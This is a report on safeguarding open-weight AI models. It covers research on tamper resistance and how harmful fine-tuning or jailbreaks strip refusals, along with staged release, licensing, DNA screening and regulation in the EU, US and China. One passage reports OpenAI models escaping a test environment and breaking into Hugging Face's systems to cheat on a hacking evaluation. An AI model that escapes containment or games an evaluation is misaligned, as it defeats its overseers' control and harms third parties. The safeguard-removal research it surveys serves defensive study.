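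The number of steps can also depend on which weights the developer uses to represent the model, because two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a filtered "Deep Ignorance" model without changing its answers. The model then relearned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model (68.9% correct), getting 69.3% correct. With its original weights, it got only 58.5% correct.

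They suggest that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. Their evidence is too limited to support that, since they ran each test three times and for only 293 steps. On questions held back from the retraining, the filtered model in its new form still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% compared with 60%). But the result does mean that testing the weights exactly as published can overstate how long a safeguard will last.

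A model can also look safe because it has stopped working. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, deal with this by multiplying two numbers at regular intervals during harmful retraining:

resistance = safety × capability

Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score is the product of the two, so a model with 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for capability gets only 0.09. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, had the highest overall score of the 11 models, 0.358. This exposes a weakness in the measure, because a model that was never good at biology gets a high safety value without having resisted harmful fine-tuning.

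### Training against simulated tampering

In one family of defences, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that TAR was the first method to hold up under the paper's tests, claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and concluded that progress on the problem "is tractable".

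Qi and colleagues tested TAR again that year, along with RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's internal response to harmful text more like random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both claims failed under small changes to the tests. When Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests several times, the results varied widely, and in the worst runs the defended models were nearly as harmful or as knowledgeable as undefended ones. The TAR model's score on hazardous biology rose from about 25% (chance) to more than 60%.

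TAR also damaged the model. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after its developers applied the later of two versions of TAR.

| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The defended model often answered innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original did. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's later test, TAR came last of the 11 models because its capability had collapsed.

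### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model while keeping everything else. Some methods train the model to do badly on text about the subject, and others scramble its internal response to such text. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with TAR and RepNoise on one Llama model in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. The treated models initially scored between 20% and 34% on hazardous biology questions. In most tests, their scores returned to about 60% within 20 to 130 fine-tuning steps, although some models resisted for around 500.

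An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps to explain why. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean by training it to copy the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable. But when the researchers trained both on some Korean text, the model that had originally been trained on Korean learned it much faster, because traces of the language had survived in its weights.

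A new network trained to copy the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning a subject first, then training a new network to imitate the result, which is called distillation. A variant that needs less computing partly scrambles the old network's weights, then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, this variant matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

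This is the most promising of the unlearning results, but the language model had only 100 million parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be a very large sum. Developers who already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones could add the unlearning step for much less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which presents another method, warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

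### Making harmful retraining costly

SEAM, a method introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), is meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model. Each step of training moves the weights in the direction that most improves the model's answers to the training examples. SEAM trains the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers. Retraining the model on harmful data should therefore make it worse at everything else.

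SEAM slightly lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on general tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. After the most intensive harmful retraining, the SEAM model's score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. After milder retraining, the model stayed useful but gave few harmful answers. SEAM also reduced the accidental loss of refusals. Both the original and the SEAM model were fine-tuned on sensitive but harmless questions. The original, which had refused every request in a set of unsafe ones, then refused 90% of them, while the SEAM model still refused 98%.

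Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that it may not work on very large ones. They also say that attackers might find ways to give a model a specific harmful skill while preserving its general ability.

Another design, SpecDef, slows down all further training. Training resembles walking down into a valley in the dark, and the more sharply the valley curves, the shorter the steps have to be to avoid overshooting. SpecDef sharpens the curve without changing the model's answers. For the fastest standard method of training, the minimum number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so 100 times the curvature requires about ten times as many steps. Applying SpecDef to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

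Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, who developed SpecDef, also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the extra size needed grows only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The researchers consider such methods useful mainly for preventing accidental misuse, and think that stopping a determined attacker will take a different approach.

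None of these designs would keep a text-only model limited to text. Baseten enabled GLM-5.2 to process images without changing any of its weights, so resistance to fine-tuning would not have prevented this.

### The study of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. A grading program called StrongREJECT scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. For each combination of model and method, the researchers searched for the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth.

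Without that last condition, one model reached a high harm score while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state would be of little use to anyone planning a complicated crime.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence built in, and none clearly succeeded. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's ability and reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate tampering.

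Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and again none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tuned two against a much weaker attack. One of the two, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack raised every defended model's score to at least 0.82. A developer who tests only against weak attacks could easily believe that such a defence works.

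In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model will remain safe. The study supports him, but its evidence on the most capable open models is more limited than the title suggests. None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so greater size doesn't appear to protect a model. The study also left out models with filtered training data. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether a convincing set of instructions would work, so a high score shows that a model's refusals are gone but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

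Since 2024, testing has improved more than the defences have. Researchers can now compare methods on the same attacks, and they have learned to check models for lost ability. But according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning for defences added after the main training, while developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. Some recent defences fail even when the attacker doesn't retrain the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that harmful requests succeeded against the defended models less than 10% of the time before the attacks and between 16% and 97% of the time after them.

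### Whether raising the cost is worthwhile

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal difficult enough to deter people. That could stop those with little money or skill, and might delay others while governments and companies prepare.

*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates how much removing a safeguard must cost at release for removal to still cost $10,000 three years later. If better hardware and methods make training 4.2 times cheaper each year, costs fall by a factor of about 74 over the three years, so the initial cost must be about $740,000. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the figure is about $27,000. Even that is more than 100 times the $200 estimate for "Deep Ignorance". Larger models might be more expensive to retrain, but they may also need fewer examples, and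 the post reports finding no published measurements of the net effect.

The stronger objection is that only one person has to pay. Suppose 1,000 people want a model without refusals, and removing them costs $10,000. Perhaps five would pay, but if one of them publishes the result, the other 995 can get it for free. People already share many altered models, so a developer should expect this to happen with any popular model. Raising the cost therefore prevents removal only if the cost exceeds what the most willing capable person would pay. Many people also have harmless reasons to pay to remove general refusals, such as annoyance at a model that declines too often.

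Specialised knowledge may be different. Few people want a chatbot that has relearned dangerous virology, and those who do may prefer not to advertise it. Each group might then have to find the documents and do the retraining itself, so making this harder would stop more groups. Resistance to relearning is therefore a more worthwhile goal than resistance to losing refusals, although one leaked copy of a retrained model would still undo it.

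For now, tamper resistance is most useful for keeping fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals by accident, because a company that wants to keep the refusals has no reason to attack them or share a version without them. It is a weak reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

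## Controls on access and defences outside the model

Enough retraining can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on who can get the weights and what obstacles a misuser meets outside the model. The developer has the most control before release and loses some of it at each step towards publication.

### Audits and staged release

An outside audit can persuade a developer not to publish a model. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors the weights so they can test the worst case.

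Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None found that Inkling would add meaningful risk beyond that of existing open models. However, Thinking Machines did the harmful fine-tuning itself, which is the test of an open model that most needs an independent check.

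The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle several modalities made harmful help easier to use. It tested the model with harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that resembled them, in 17 languages and with text, image and audio inputs. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Few developers have said that they considered modality when making a release decision.

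In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, then gradually widens access, and publishes the weights last. Security teams can use the early stages to repair their systems, and the developer can halt the release if it sees serious misuse. One possible middle stage is a hosted fine-tuning service, where customers train the model on their own data but never receive the weights. Thinking Machines argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest because it sells such a service, called Tinker. Hosted fine-tuning also doesn't suit a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere.

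Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a staged release by a leading open-weight developer. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners, and only those partners could use its most sensitive hacking features during that time. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

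Some techniques would let a developer share part of a model and keep control of the rest. The developer could run some layers on the customer's computer and others on its own, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues find all three immature. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, sending data back and forth slows the model down, and the encryption method is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any leading open model has.

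### Licences and gated downloads

A licence sets conditions on what people may do with a model. It influences companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but someone planning a crime will ignore it. When people modify and repost a model, the original restrictions often don't carry over, as Tse and colleagues note. GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

A gated download requires people to identify themselves and get approval before they receive the weights. This keeps out casual misusers and gives the developer a list of recipients, but the restriction fails as soon as one recipient shares the file. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

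The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, and they act independently, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 100 recipients the chance is 39%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. Gating can therefore work for a small group of auditors or security teams, but for a large public it mostly delays the spread of the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose limiting access to verified users, which would be far easier to enforce if those users ran the model on the developer's machines instead of downloading the weights.

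### Platforms, cloud providers and tracing

Once a model is published, the companies that distribute and run it have more control than the developer. A platform such as Hugging Face or China's ModelScope can remove versions altered for abuse, though this mainly stops casual users. Platforms host so many models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues, and testing each one for hidden abilities would take a lot of computing power.

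Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, because someone who wants to run a model such as Kimi K3 will probably rent the processors. The provider can check who the customer is and close the account after a complaint. But a customer who rents bare machines can run any software on them, and the provider may not know which model is running or what it is doing. A provider that offers the model as a ready-made service can see much more. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. That is true only when people need those firms, which they don't if their model fits on a home computer.

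Researchers have several ways to trace altered copies of a model. A developer can plant a pattern in the weights, or an unusual response to a secret prompt, and later check for it in a suspected copy. Investigators can also compare two models' weights to estimate whether one was derived from the other. These methods help catch a company that breaks a licence or a platform user who reposts a forbidden model under a new name. However, a skilled person can remove the planted marks, and comparing weights requires access to the suspect's copy. Even a successful trace identifies the original model rather than the person who misused it, which is little help if a million people have downloaded that model.

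A developer has no usage records for a downloaded model, so reports of incidents from victims, security companies and the police are one of the few ways it can learn how people misuse the model. Tse and colleagues suggest also watching for abuse of similar hosted models, since people may be doing the same things with downloaded ones. The developer can use this information to warn likely targets and change its plans for the next release.

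### Screening DNA orders

Some defences work regardless of which model a misuser has. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks apply equally whether the buyer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and whether or not the model could read images.

Even if most DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA, so they don't need to order it from a supplier. Tse and colleagues list mandatory screening among the measures that would help society withstand more capable open models. In Reflection AI's simulated test, Kimi K3 had some success at getting past such checks, so screening software also has to improve as models do. DNA screening doesn't protect against chemical weapons, for which suppliers would have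 to monitor different materials.

### Patching before open models catch up

For hacking, the main defence is to repair flawed software during the four to seven months before open models catch up with closed ones. How much of that lag is left over depends on how quickly defenders act:

time to spare = lag − (wait for access + time to find and repair flaws + time to install the repairs)

Suppose the lag is 150 days, defenders wait 30 days for access to the closed model, and software makers take another 45 to find and repair the flaws. A technology company that installs the repairs in a week finishes 68 days early. A hospital that needs four months finishes 45 days late. If the open model's developer delays its release by two weeks, as Z.ai did, the hospital is still exposed for a month. If the hospital instead halved its installation time, it would finish 15 days early without any delay to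 the release.

Repairing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026. AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this. Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects, and it offers to scan other projects' code for their maintainers. Somebody still has to write and test each repair, and many of these projects depend on volunteers. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes users who are slow to install it easier targets.

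Developers can shorten the wait for defenders by giving them access first. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare before the public got it. But defenders outside the group have to wait, and they may not know in advance that they will need the model.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse an attack by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and broken into its systems to cheat on a hacking evaluation. It tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence consisted of real attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. A closed service could avoid this problem by approving security teams before an emergency, but it would have to approve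 far more teams than a small early-access programme does.

### European and American law

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission decides which models count partly by the kind of output they produce. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A large model restricted to text would therefore normally still be covered.

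The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its documentation requirements if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about it. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not the weights are open.

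Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider, but only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who strip safeguards from open models don't take on a provider's duties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It does not exempt open-weight models or distinguish between modalities. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and smaller developers have lighter duties. All must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

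New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same revenue threshold, with 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws can reach a company like Meta, but the computing threshold may exclude many capable open models. A common estimate of the calculations needed for the main part of training is:

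calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token. A model of that size would pass the European threshold for systemic risk after training on about 40 trillion tokens, and California's after about 400 trillion. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Further training by trial and error adds to the total computation, sometimes substantially, so this calculation can't show that any particular model is exempt.

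Federal review of AI models in the US is voluntary and reportedly excludes American open-weight models. The White House described the scheme to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. Developers are to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources in the American press. Open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the White House had not published the framework by September.

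A review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because an open model's developer can't act on a problem that testers find after the weights are released. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became publicly available. Still, it makes some sense to start pre-release reviews with closed models, because they reach new abilities first.

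### Chinese rules

China's existing AI rules mainly address political content and social stability rather than catastrophic misuse, according to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, whom The Next Web cites. A national standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, state forbidden uses and warn users about risks. Beijing has had strategic reasons to support open weights, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports.

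That support may be weakening. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

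China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

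AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China's draft export rules cover running a restricted model abroad but exclude access through a developer's online service. If the final rules treat a public download as an export, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to sell access to their best models instead of publishing them. The draft hasn't stopped publication so far, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

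### What export controls can reach

Export controls work on things that somebody can withhold, such as chips, unpublished weights and accounts on a hosted service. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped the controls that May.

Export controls can cover hosted models, but they can be clumsy. A June 2026 order required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, even inside the United States, which led Anthropic to switch them off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

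The main way to constrain foreign developers is to limit their access to computing hardware. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, partly because they would slow the training of models that American law can't reach. It also wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of doing this. The Treasury secretary threatened to add Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Uren cites two experts, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains how good Kimi K3 is. If they are right, stopping it would slow Chinese developers less than Anthropic hopes. None of these measures would affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

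### Objections to controlling access

Critics say that access controls bind only developers who cooperate. If American companies stop publishing their best models, users can switch to Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would spread Chinese models around the world without slowing China's progress. The objection is strong against rules in one country, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. It would weaken if China adopted its own limits, as its draft suggests it might. It hardly applies to DNA screening or faster patching, which protect people even from models whose developers ignore the rules.

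Other critics think the controls would harm research and competition too much. A second article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse at home. Microsoft's open letter says that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

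Much of this criticism is about bans, and milder controls would do less harm. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. A rule that covered only the few most capable models would leave researchers and small companies free to download all the others. It would still hurt people who study the newest systems, unless developers gave them supervised access to the weights.

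In the United States, a licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts have usually expected such systems to have clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and prompt review by a judge. A deadline would limit how long the government could hold back a model for testing.
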